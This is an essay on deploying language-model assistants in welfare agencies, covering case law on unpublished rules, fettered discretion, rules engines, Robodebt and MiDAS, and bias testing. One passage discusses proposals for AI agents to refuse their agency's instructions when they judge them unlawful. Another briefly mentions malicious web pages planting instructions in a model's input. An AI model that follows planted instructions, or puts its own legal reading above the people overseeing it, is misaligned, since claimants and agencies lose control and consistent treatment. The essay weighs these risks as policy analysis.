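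*Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) shows when an agency's interpretation of a regulation becomes a new rule. Hoctor, a dealer in exotic animals, kept lions and tigers behind a six-foot perimeter fence. The regulation required housing strong enough to contain the animals, but an internal memo told inspectors to insist on an eight-foot fence. The appeals court held that the department could not derive the eight-foot requirement from the regulation by interpretation. The requirement was a new rule, so the department should have consulted the public first.

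Prompt writers will often want to replace a standard with a number, as that memo did, because a number is easier to follow. But an instruction to "treat a third missed appointment as lacking good cause" makes a new rule, whereas "explain that good cause means circumstances beyond the person's control" restates the regulation.

Putting a rule in an informal document doesn't exempt it from procedural requirements. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the government had posted a spreadsheet online with figures that reflected a new way of calculating payments to hospitals under Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The Supreme Court held that Medicare's own statute required notice and comment. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), officials had refused welfare to a Native American man who lived just outside his reservation, relying on a restriction that appeared only in an internal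 manual. The Supreme Court would not let them use the unpublished rule against him. A restriction that appears only in a system prompt is even harder for claimants to find than one in an internal manual.

American courts often ask whether a supposed policy statement leaves officials free to depart from it. A line in a manual may pass that test because caseworkers sometimes ignore it. But if an agency copies the line into a language model's prompt and the model follows it every time, the line starts to work as a binding rule. The agency could reply that the assistant only gives information and binds nobody. That reply is fair if people can still easily make a claim, but weak if the assistant closes the form.

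The Act exempts rules about grants and benefits, which leaves a large gap in these protections. Several departments promised in the 1970s to consult on these rules anyway, but the health department withdrew its promise in 2025. Some programmes, including SNAP and Medicare, have their own statutory requirements, and state agencies follow state law.

English law has no general duty to consult on rules. An independent advisory committee examines most draft social security regulations, but a department can avoid that examination by putting the same restriction into guidance or a prompt. *Lumba* (2011) offers stronger protection. The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, but officials secretly followed another policy that kept nearly all of them in detention. The Supreme Court held this unlawful and said that people need to know enough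 about a policy to make informed representations before a decision. A prompt that contradicts the published guidance would have the same defect.

Agencies therefore have good reason to publish their prompts. They may need to withhold security measures or the signals a fraud model uses, but there seems to be no similar case for hiding instructions about which benefits to mention or what counts as good cause.

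### When an instruction is too rigid

A public and properly made instruction can still be unlawful if it removes a discretion that the law requires somebody to exercise. English lawyers call this fettering. The leading case is *British Oxygen* (1971). A ministry had discretion to subsidise industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse anything that cost less than £25 an item. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted that a ministry handling many applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

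The bar applies only where there is discretion. If a statute sets a weekly earnings limit, the assistant should apply it to everybody. If the statute allows payment in "exceptional circumstances", a prompt that lists four circumstances and rejects all others is unlawful. *Roberts* shows that a human signature doesn't cure the problem when the system makes departures unlikely in practice.

American law tolerates rigid rules more readily if an agency has made them publicly. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a table of regulations that determined whether jobs existed for disability claimants of a given age, education, work experience and physical capacity. Officials still had to assess each claimant's abilities individually, but they didn't have to prove in every case that suitable jobs existed. A state agency could reasonably want its assistant to rely on such a table,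 but the assistant could not rely on one that a contractor had put into the prompt.

The rule against fettering discretion seems to conflict with equal treatment, since officials differ in when they make exceptions. An agency can reduce the conflict by giving everyone the same chance to seek an exception. If an assistant's prompt allows flexibility "when the user provides compelling reasons", the assistant may end up making exceptions mainly for people who argue, and articulate users will get further than others with the same facts. It is better for the assistant to tell every user in the relevant situation that exceptions exist, ask them all the same questions and send the answers to an official.

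### Conflicts between developer, agency and user

The assistant follows the agency's instructions alongside the general principles its developer trained it to follow and the requests users make. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives customers who build on the model considerable freedom, on the assumption that they may have legitimate reasons for instructions they don't explain. But customers can't turn Claude against its users. Whatever a customer instructs, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and refuse to take part in clearly illegal discrimination against them. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" that ranks the company's own basic rules above the customer's instructions, and the customer's instructions above the user's.

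Suppose an agency tells its assistant to discuss only the agency's own benefits, and a user asks for help with rent, which another department provides. Under Anthropic's principles, the assistant should at least tell the user that it can't help with rent here. It doesn't have to name the benefit or the department. This minimum protects the user from being misled, but an agency that takes seriously the need to offer help unprompted would want the assistant to do much more.

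The protection against discrimination is limited too, because it covers clear illegality. It would apply to an instruction to give worse help to one ethnic group, but probably not to the closed list of reasons for "good cause", because a model has no obvious way to detect that the agency misread the regulation. So agencies can't treat a developer's principles as a legal check on their own prompts.

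The ranking of instructions also affects the policy manual. Under the Model Spec, text in attached files and search results is treated by default as information with no authority, so that instructions on a malicious web page don't control the model. An agency that supplies its manual as a file or through search should therefore state in the prompt which parts the assistant must follow, and what takes priority if they conflict.

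Users' requests should normally prevail on presentation and nothing else, and the agency's instructions should state this.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes instead that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people directing them want otherwise, and argues that this matters most in government. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a state that replaces them with perfectly obedient software loses that check. The proposal is convincing for flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to destroy evidence. It is riskier for ordinary benefits law, where the legal answer is often disputed. If a model overrides the agency's reading of the law whenever its own differs, it may apply the law differently to two claimants depending on how they phrased the question. When an instruction appears unlawful, the agent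 should stop before it does any harm, tell the user that an official needs to look at the matter, and report the conflict to the agency.

### The federal rules on unbiased AI

American federal agencies have to reconcile all this with a procurement policy on bias. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told them to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to put these principles into their contracts and obtain basic documentation from vendors.

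The truthfulness principle helps claimants, and the documentation could too. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, which an auditor would also need to investigate unequal answers.

The neutrality principle is harder to apply because the order names DEI as its main example of an ideology. Unlike Fox's question, the order describes what it means by the term, and its description covers ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as well as discrimination based on race or sex. Nothing in the two principles requires a vendor to avoid testing whether its model gives worse answers to speakers of African American English, but a nervous vendor might read that description and conclude that it shouldn't. An instruction to give the same benefits information in reply to any dialect is about as neutral as an instruction can be, and a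 contract could usefully include it in those words.

The policy covers federal purchasing, so it doesn't bind a state that buys its own assistant for food assistance or unemployment insurance.

### Whose interests the assistant should serve

Whether an assistant should be neutral between the claimant and the state is a separate question from whether it should be neutral between political views. The Indiana prompt, which requires a "helpful, respectful, and neutral tone", doesn't resolve it. A welfare adviser at a charity looks for the best lawful result for the client, while an official deciding a claim has to be impartial. Agencies tend to describe their assistants as if they were advisers, but don't instruct them to look for the best result for the claimant.

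The case for a neutral assistant is that public money belongs to everyone, and that an eager adviser might coach people to describe their health in the terms that score the most points. It would also be odd for the state to argue a claimant's case and then assess it. But a neutral assistant that only answers questions favours people who already know what to ask. Jo and colleagues cite survey research from 2004 suggesting that many people eligible for food assistance wrongly believed they weren't.

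English law already suggests a workable position. In *Kerr* (2004), the House of Lords described a benefit claim as a cooperative investigation rather than a contest. The department knows which questions matter, so it has to ask them, and a claimant shouldn't lose because of a gap the department could have filled. An assistant that followed this model would help the claimant find every benefit and relevant fact, but stay neutral about whether the facts are good enough. For example, it would explain to someone with a bad back that they need to say how far they can walk on most days and should describe bad days as well, but it would not suggest a distance.

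Users also need to know how the agency may use what they tell the assistant. The ten applicants whom Jo and colleagues interviewed about a prototype expected to speak more openly to an AI system than to a caseworker, and to feel "watched less". The sample is small and the system was only a prototype, but the expectation is understandable, and with a government system it may be badly wrong. Someone who mentions a few cash jobs to a friendly assistant may be creating evidence for an investigator. The assistant's first message to every user should therefore explain who can read the conversation and what the agency may use it for, rather than the agency waiting to give this notice until someone starts to confess.

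### Drafting an instruction for "good cause"

The problems with the prompt in the table are easier to see if it is written out in full. A busy team could easily produce something like this:

> Good cause means illness, a household emergency, no transport or no childcare. If the user's reason is not on this list, explain politely that they do not have good cause.

This instruction is unlawful because it treats an open list as closed and leaves no room for anything new, even though it is clear, short and consistent and would probably do well in a test of whether the model follows instructions. Replacing it with "use your judgement to decide whether the user has good cause" would avoid the rigidity but leave the whole question to the model, which might judge the same reason differently when someone expresses it badly.

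A better version limits the assistant to work it can do in the same way for everyone:

> When a user says they missed, or may miss, a SNAP work requirement:
>
> 1. Explain that the rules excuse people who had good cause, which means circumstances beyond their control. Give the examples in the federal regulation: illness, having to care for a sick household member, a household emergency, no transport, or no adequate childcare for a child aged 6 to 11. Always add that other reasons can count.
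> 2. Ask what happened, when it happened and whether anything outside their control stopped them. Ask all three, however much or little the user has written, unless the answer is already clear.
> 3. Leave it to an official to decide whether the reason is good enough, and do not suggest that it is too weak to report.
> 4. Explain how to report the reason and give the deadline from the user's notice. If you do not have the notice, ask for the date on it.
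> 5. If the user wants to send the reason now, keep their own words and show them the text first.
>
> Source: 7 CFR 273.7(i). Policy owner and date of last check: [to be completed].

The woman who avoided her former partner would now learn that her reason might count, and an official would hear it. The instruction doesn't create a threshold that the regulation lacks, so it is much less likely to need public consultation. The phrase "unless the answer is already clear" in step 2 is still a weak point. It spares fluent users some repetition, but it lets the model decide what is clear. An agency that found differences in testing should remove the phrase.

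The better version is several times as long, and a prompt that treated every term this way would become unwieldy. It also sends more cases to officials, who differ about what counts as good cause. The state could reduce those differences by publishing examples of reasons it has accepted, while still allowing others.

Before using the instruction, the agency should give it to a few lawyers and caseworkers separately, with a dozen awkward cases, and ask each what the assistant ought to do. Where they disagree, either the wording needs more work or the agency hasn't yet answered a policy question.

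## Keeping the calculation of entitlement apart from the conversation

The "good cause" instruction sends the question to an official because the law calls for judgement, but much of benefits law doesn't. An earnings limit, a rate per child or the date of a first payment can go into a rules engine, which is ordinary software that applies coded legal rules to stated facts and always gives the same result for the same facts. If the engine does the calculation and the language model only talks to the claimant, the model's poor wording can't alter the calculation itself, though it can still affect the facts entered into the engine.

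### Three designs

| Design | Data flow | Consistency | Cost | Law it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | The claimant's words and the legal text go into the model, which returns a result | Weak, because the result can change with the wording | Cheap to build, hard to check | Low-stakes sorting, such as finding the right form |
| The model gathers facts and a rules engine decides | The model turns the claimant's words into a list of facts, the claimant confirms them, the engine calculates and the model explains the result | The same facts always give the same result | Somebody must code, test and update every rule | Rates, thresholds, dates and household sizes |
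| The model only explains official text | Software finds the relevant guidance and the model explains it; an official or another system decides any claim | Everyone gets the same source text, but explanations vary | Cheap for the agency, but claimants must apply the text to their own case | Open standards such as "good cause" |

GOV.UK Chat explains official text. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with coded rules, describes a stricter version in which the model only picks the relevant passage and software displays it word for word. The model then can't drop a warning while paraphrasing, but people who struggle with official prose get less help.

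The best comparison of the other two designs comes from tax. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used 100 invented American cases and nine sections of the federal tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity and translated by hand into a programming language. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. OpenAI's GPT-5 got these results:

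| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the law and calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| The model codes both the law and the facts, and software calculates | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| The model codes only the facts, and software applies the hand-coded law | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| As in the previous row, but two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 |

The hand-coded law gives the correct tax whenever the facts are coded correctly, so the nine remaining errors must have come from the model's reading of the cases. Newer models would make fewer, but real claimants write much messier accounts than the researchers did. An agency can reduce errors further by letting the model leave more cases unanswered. The older GPT-4.1 made no errors when it had to reach the same figure both by its own arithmetic and through the coded law, but it answered only 47 of the 100 cases.

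Jurayj and colleagues also estimated the cost of mistakes and refusals to answer. They counted the excess when tax was overpaid, a 20% penalty for a large underpayment, and $270 for a refusal, which is what the average American spends on filing. GPT-5 with the hand-coded law cost about $16 a case, compared with roughly $300 when it worked alone, although the margin of error on the $300 estimate is nearly as large as the estimate itself. A benefits agency would need different figures, because someone wrongly refused a payment can lose their home.

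Accuracy alone may not justify a rules engine for much longer. In one of Handschuh and colleagues' tests, on 376 contract documents, a model working alone answered single questions and four-step chains of reasoning correctly. It got none of the six questions that required complete lists right, while the model combined with rules answered all ten questions correctly. For a simple eligibility question, the gain in accuracy may be small. The better reason to use an engine is that a lawyer can read the coded rule before it affects anybody, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

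Discretionary standards such as "exceptional circumstances" are hard to code because software has no fixed measure to check them against, as it does with an income limit. It can be tempting to replace the standard with something measurable. Terry Carney, writing in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), describes how Australia did this with its disability pension. Officials used to ask whether the particular applicant was 85% incapacitated for work. Since the 1990s applicants have needed a minimum score on tables of impairments, and this and related changes significantly reduced the number who qualified. A parliament, not a project team, has the authority to make such a change. Where the discretionary standard remains, the engine can settle the questions that have fixed answers and pass the rest to an official.

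### Language models that write the code

Governments have been translating legislation into computer code for some years, under the name "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand started in 2018 with its Better Rules programme. In the same year, Denmark began requiring new laws to be "digital-ready", meaning suitable for software to apply. French tax officials have also coded parts of the tax law. Most projects are still pilots and concentrate on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility and tax calculation. Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it.

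In March 2025, a team at Georgetown University reported four experiments using AI models with the rules of two American programmes for people on low incomes, SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health coverage). Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* explains that the models produced better code when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple. Web chatbots gave mixed results and often stated wrong information confidently. The team wanted people to review everything the models produced.

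Handschuh and colleagues tested a way of automating part of that review. They gave a model one policy sentence, which said that claims above 500 francs need a receipt, and ran the code it wrote on six cases it hadn't seen. The final code passed in all five trials, three times at the first attempt and twice after the model corrected a punctuation error. In a larger test, error messages that named the fix raised successful repairs from 8 to 14 out of 15.

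A welfare code is far more complex than one sentence about receipts. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), another trial of turning policy into rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect ones. Test cases catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, so code can pass them all and still be wrong about a claimant with two part-time jobs. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses models to produce Python code with separate parts for rules, exemptions and cross-references, which lawyers can inspect and test. Making the code checkable is the right priority, because models have made drafting easy and most of the remaining work is in checking.

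### Checking food-assistance notices in California

Coded law can also check letters that officials have written. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a checker for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network, in this case OpenAI's o1 language model, translates text into formal logic and conventional software then reasons with it. A county that refuses or stops CalFresh must send a notice giving its reasons. The checker works in four steps:

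1. Software divides the state's CalFresh manual into provisions and builds a fixed vocabulary from them, with terms such as "GrossIncome" and "HouseholdSize".
2. The language model rewrites each provision as a logical rule, which the system stores with its section number. For example, section 63-409.111 becomes: if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible.
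3. The model translates the reasons in the notice into the same vocabulary, and the system adds the facts of the case and the outcome.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, tests the rules, facts, reasons and outcome. If they conflict, it returns a small group of provisions that are involved.

San Diego County had stopped one man's CalFresh because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month in a part-time job and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The solver found the county's notice consistent with the rule. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the reasons the same, the solver found a contradiction and identified section 63-409.111.

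Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did the same with 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver correctly distinguished original from reversed outcomes in every category except student status, where it was right 90% of the time. It was worse at identifying the provision at fault. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and irrelevant provisions, was 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income.

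This was an easy test. A letter that approves a claim because the claimant earns too much contradicts itself, and a careful reader could see that without opening the manual. Real notices are more likely to use the wrong limit or omit a deduction, but the reversed cases contained no such errors. The model may also misread a term the same way in both the manual and the notice, so that they appear to agree.

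The San Diego case shows how much depends on the coding. For a household of one, the hearing decision gives an ordinary income limit of $1,354 and a higher limit of $2,082 for a broader category of household. The researchers' example uses only the higher limit. This man's income exceeded both, but for somebody with an income of $1,700 the result would depend on which limit the coder had chosen. Determining his income also required judgement. The rules count only money that is reasonably certain to arrive, and he had testified that his unemployment benefit might end that month, so an official had to decide whether to count it before the solver could use a figure.

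The researchers don't treat passing the check as proof that a decision is right. The checker could still be a useful filter before letters go out, especially if the agency tests it on notices with realistic mistakes.

### How unequal treatment returns

A rules engine treats identical facts identically, but the assistant still determines which facts the engine receives. If the assistant chooses the questions, it may ask one parent about childcare costs and not another who pays just as much. An engine that reads a missing figure as zero will then give the second parent a lower award, with no visible error in the calculation.

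Free text causes a similar problem. A father writes that "my lad stops with me half the week, more in the holidays". The model could record one child in the household, no child, or an unanswered question, and each could produce a different award. If another father with the same arrangement writes that his son lives with him for four nights a week, his answer leaves much less room for interpretation. Differences in writing style can therefore affect the facts the model passes to the engine.

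The choice of programme matters even more, because if the model suggests a carer's benefit to one person and a job-search page to another in the same position, the engine never calculates the second person's entitlement to the benefit.

Cases that the system refuses to answer can also produce inequality, because they go to officials who may be hard to reach. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, analyse *Holmes v. Knodell*, in which a federal court found that Missouri's SNAP call centres had violated due process. Applicants had to complete an interview, but some rang ten or twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons of this kind rather than ineligibility. The problem was congestion, not a bad rule in the state's software. Refusing 10% of cases is sensibly cautious if an official picks them up the same day. Otherwise it creates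 another queue, in which people who write unclearly will probably be over-represented.

### Fixed questions, confirmed facts and limited memory

The agency can have a rules engine, rather than the model, choose the questions. The engine's code lists the facts each calculation needs, so it can generate questions for those still missing. The model can rephrase a question for someone who doesn't understand it, without skipping it. To choose between programmes, the assistant can ask everyone who enquires about entitlement the same short set of questions about age, household, housing, income, health and caring, and the engine can then check every programme. Somebody who only wants an office address shouldn't have to answer these questions.

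If a claimant has not answered a question, the system should record the answer as unknown. The system that Handschuh and colleagues use treats a missing fact as "unknown" by default, and it records failed calls to the model, unclear answers and unknown facts separately. An agency that stores all three as "no" will be unable to tell later which claimants were ineligible and which the assistant misunderstood.

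Claimants should see the facts the engine will use before it calculates anything. It helps to put each fact next to the words it came from and to ask about events instead of legal categories. The father above could say how many nights his son usually stays, but he would have to interpret the law to answer "Is your son a member of your household?" Claimants are unlikely to read 30 confirmations carefully, so the engine can run the calculation on each plausible reading and ask for confirmation only where the result would change.

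Handschuh and colleagues add an automatic check, which accepts a fact only if the model can quote the words that support it. This catches invented facts, but not misreadings of a genuine quotation. The check can also reject correct facts. In their test with a small open model, accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone. For a benefits agency, one concern is that a model may correct someone's spelling as it quotes them, so that the quotation no longer matches. The check would then reject more facts from people who spell badly, so the agency should let the comparison tolerate such differences or ask the claimant before discarding anything.

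The assistant's memory needs similar limits. The assistant can store facts that the claimant has confirmed, with the date and source of each, and ask again once they are likely to have changed. Only these facts should pass from earlier conversations to the engine. If the claimant withdraws one, the system should also remove any conclusion that depended on it. With these limits, a claimant who clears the memory will have to answer more questions but will get the same result.

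### Robodebt

An agency could adopt all these measures and still apply an unlawful rule to everyone. Australia did something close to this from July 2015 to November 2019 with the scheme known as Robodebt, which used ordinary data-matching software and no language model.

Under Australian law, payments such as Newstart, for unemployed people, depended on the claimant's income in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had the income claimants had reported at the time and could get their earnings over longer periods from the tax office. Its software spread the tax-office figure evenly across the fortnights and compared this average with each report. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes years afterwards. If they couldn't, it issued a debt, which it could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

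The error is easy to see with a hypothetical benefit that pays 600 a fortnight, minus half of any income above 150. A woman earns 1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the next 13, when she has no income. She correctly receives 600 each fortnight.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | 13 × 1,500 | 19,500 |
| Average per fortnight | 19,500 ÷ 26 | 750 |
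| Supposed cut to each payment | (750 − 150) ÷ 2 | 300 |
| False debt | 13 × 300 | 3,900 |

Averaging moved half her wages into months when she was out of work. If she had earned a steady 750 all year and claimed in the second half, a cut of 300 would have been correct. The software therefore treated two people with the same annual income alike, although by law their entitlement depended on when they earned it. Comparing her with another claimant who had the same pattern of work would not reveal the error, since both would get the same false debt. A checker like the one for CalFresh would also miss the error in the department's letter if somebody entered the average as her income.

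Very few of the people concerned had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and summarised the results for Austaxpolicy. Only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. Among those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight.

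To claim a debt, the department legally had to show that someone had received money they weren't entitled to, but an annual income total can't prove what a casual worker earned in a particular fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the department had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that the person earned more than they had reported. The declaration left room for averaging where there was evidence that the person had earned a constant wage.

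The government had received warnings before the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out the Royal Commission's account. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change. By 3 March, the cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department's way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

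Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it, and according to Carney, tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. The breakthrough was a test case brought by Deanna Amato, who, like the woman in the example, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student allowance for the second. The department had originally demanded A$2,754, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that in November 2019, days before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt, a 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful.

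A class action that began the same month revealed that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Murphy called the episode a "shameful chapter" and approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

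The Royal Commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, then made public thousands of documents that the claimants hadn't seen. Two members of the class action used them to argue that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement before a court decided the point. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved A$475 million in further compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

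Besides averaging, officials used another doubtful method, income apportionment, to calculate payments until the law changed in December 2020. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated this method. Services Australia paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it sought legal advice.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS also averaged people's income but, unlike Robodebt, treated the resulting discrepancies as fraud. The news site Michigan Advance reports that the state accused at least 40,000 people and demanded roughly five times what they had received in benefits. The auditor general later found no fraud in about 20,500 of the 22,000 cases reviewed.

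Fraud requires intent, so finding it means judging someone's state of mind. MiDAS replaced that judgement with a check that software could make, whether two figures matched. The check was consistent, but it did not establish intent. People had ten days to respond to a flag. According to Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, they could get a human to look at their case only by appealing to an administrative law judge, and even then nobody could explain how the system had reached its conclusion.

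Claimants sued the state and its officials. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed due process claims against agency staff to proceed. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a class action, the Michigan Supreme Court held that people who said the agency had taken their wages or tax refunds without a fair hearing could seek damages under the state constitution. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

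Software can also break the law by adding a condition. In *Barry v. Lyon*, another Michigan case, the state automatically matched food-assistance recipients against police records of outstanding warrants and cut off people whom federal law didn't disqualify. Daw and colleagues point out that this was easy to fix, because the state only had to remove the match. Correcting MiDAS would have required someone to decide how officials should establish intent.

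### Checking the rule before the software applies it

An agency should test separately whether the coded rule is lawful and whether the engine applies it consistently. Lawyers can work through a set of cases by hand from the statute, without seeing the code, and compare their answers with the engine's. The cases should include irregular earnings, a job that ends halfway through the year and a change of household, because errors such as averaging income don't show up for people whose circumstances are steady.

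The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it requires a change in the law. The second recommendation addresses what happened in 2015 more directly, because government lawyers had spotted the problem without needing to see any code. Agencies also need a rule against launching a system while such a legal objection remains unanswered.

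## Testing whether similar people get similar answers

Lawyers can compare a rules engine's results with the statute, but an agency has to run experiments to find out how a language model responds to a hesitant message. The usual method is a paired test, in which testers change one feature of the person, keep the legally relevant facts the same and compare the results.

### Running a paired test

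To find out whether writing style affects what carers like Ruth and Dean hear, an agency could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the legal facts of a case and the answer the law requires.
2. Write two messages that contain all those facts and differ in one cue, such as dialect. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should check that neither message has lost a fact.
3. Send each message from a fresh account, in random order, through the complete assistant, including its prompt, search system and rules engine.
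4. Score both replies against the same checklist, covering the benefits named, the warnings, the advice on when to claim and any referral. The scorer should ignore differences in wording and shouldn't know which message produced which reply.
5. Send the same messages again, unchanged, to measure run-to-run variation.
6. Repeat this with many cases, and compare the number of pairs that differ with the number of reruns that differ.
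7. Among the pairs that differ, count how often each version did worse.

Step 6 measures sensitivity. An assistant is sensitive to a cue if changing the cue changes its answers more often than an identical rerun does. Step 7 measures bias, which occurs when the changes mostly disadvantage one group. An assistant can be highly sensitive without being biased overall, for example if it tells women less about housing benefits and men less about carers' benefits. The agency should therefore check each service separately before it reports an average difference of zero.

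### A thousand pairs

Suppose an agency tests an assistant with 1,000 pairs of messages. Each pair contains a fluent version (A) and a hesitant version (B) of the same message, and the agency records whether each reply tells an eligible carer about Universal Credit.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both replies mention it, or neither does | 948 |
| Only the reply to version A mentions it | 38 |
| Only the reply to version B mentions it | 14 |

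The agency has also sent 1,000 messages twice without changing anything, and 30 answers changed, in no consistent direction.

Changing the style changed 52 answers. Many of those changes are probably chance, since rerunning alone changes 30. But chance should favour each version about equally, and McNemar's test checks whether it did. The test ignores the 948 pairs that agree and works out

(38 − 14)² ÷ (38 + 14) = 576 ÷ 52 ≈ 11.1.

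If style made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and reach 11.1 less than one time in 1,000, so the agency can be fairly sure that its assistant favours fluent writers.

The gap is 24 in 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. Among 200,000 eligible people who write hesitantly, about 4,800 more would miss the information than if they had all written fluently. This estimate is quite uncertain. The gap could be from about 1.0 to 3.8 points, which would mean about 2,000 to 7,600 people.

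If 3% of answers change when the same person's question is rerun, about 6,000 of those 200,000 people would have got a different answer on a second attempt. An agency that tests only for bias would miss this, because no group loses out. A discrimination claim would fail for the same reason, but the agency would hardly be treating like cases alike.

A small test can easily miss a gap of this size. An agency needs roughly 700 pairs for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 2.4-point gap when about 5% of pairs differ, and about 3,000 for the same chance of detecting a one-point gap when 4% differ. These figures assume that each pair comes from a separate case. An agency that rewords 50 cases 20 times each will have 1,000 pairs, but it will learn much less about how the assistant handles new cases than it would from 1,000 separate cases, and McNemar's test doesn't account for this. Testing many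 cues increases the risk of false positives. With 20 harmless cues, on average one will pass the 3.84 threshold by chance, so the agency should set a stricter threshold in advance or repeat any test that finds a difference.

### Real conversations before benefits questions

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports the most relevant published experiment, which used real chats instead of invented messages. The data were 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants had stated their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. The researchers added each test question to the end of each conversation, so the model received it as the next message in the chat.

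The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with questions about medicine, law, politics, salaries and eligibility for US government benefits. Each benefits question gave all the facts needed to decide eligibility, and gender was never relevant. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to "yes" and "no", and used a statistical model to separate the effect of gender from the effects of age, ethnicity and conversation type.

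Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible for benefits than to tell men. This was the strongest and most consistent bias in the benefits questions. In some of the five subjects, answers shifted significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions. For non-binary users, the figure was around 10–20%. On benefits, Qwen3's answers were much more sensitive to users' identity than Llama 3's.

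Kearney and colleagues counted a question as sensitive if the difference would arise by chance less than one time in 20, so about 5% of questions would qualify even for a model whose answers didn't depend on the user. The results are well above that. But a statistically significant shift in probability doesn't necessarily change the answer a person gets. If "yes" falls from 81% to 79%, most people will see no difference.

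The set-up was also artificial. A question about burial benefits could abruptly follow a chat about abortion or religion, and every user asked it in identical words, although real users would phrase it differently. The models could answer only yes or no. An assistant that writes three paragraphs has many more ways to treat people unequally, such as by leaving out a deadline for some users. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that forced-choice tests miss failures that appear only in open-ended answers. It also found that a standard stage of training, which rewards helpful answers, increased differences between demographic groups, partly because the system that scores those answers was itself affected by demographic cues.

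### Newer models and the subject of the last chat

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with three other models, including the recent Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. They recorded the answers the models actually gave. Where demographic groups differed significantly on benefits questions, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged 2.22 percentage points and was at most 4.86.

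The researchers call these differences minimal, which is fair if the question is whether models hold strong prejudices. But a difference of 2.22 points is close to the gap in the worked example, which affected thousands of people.

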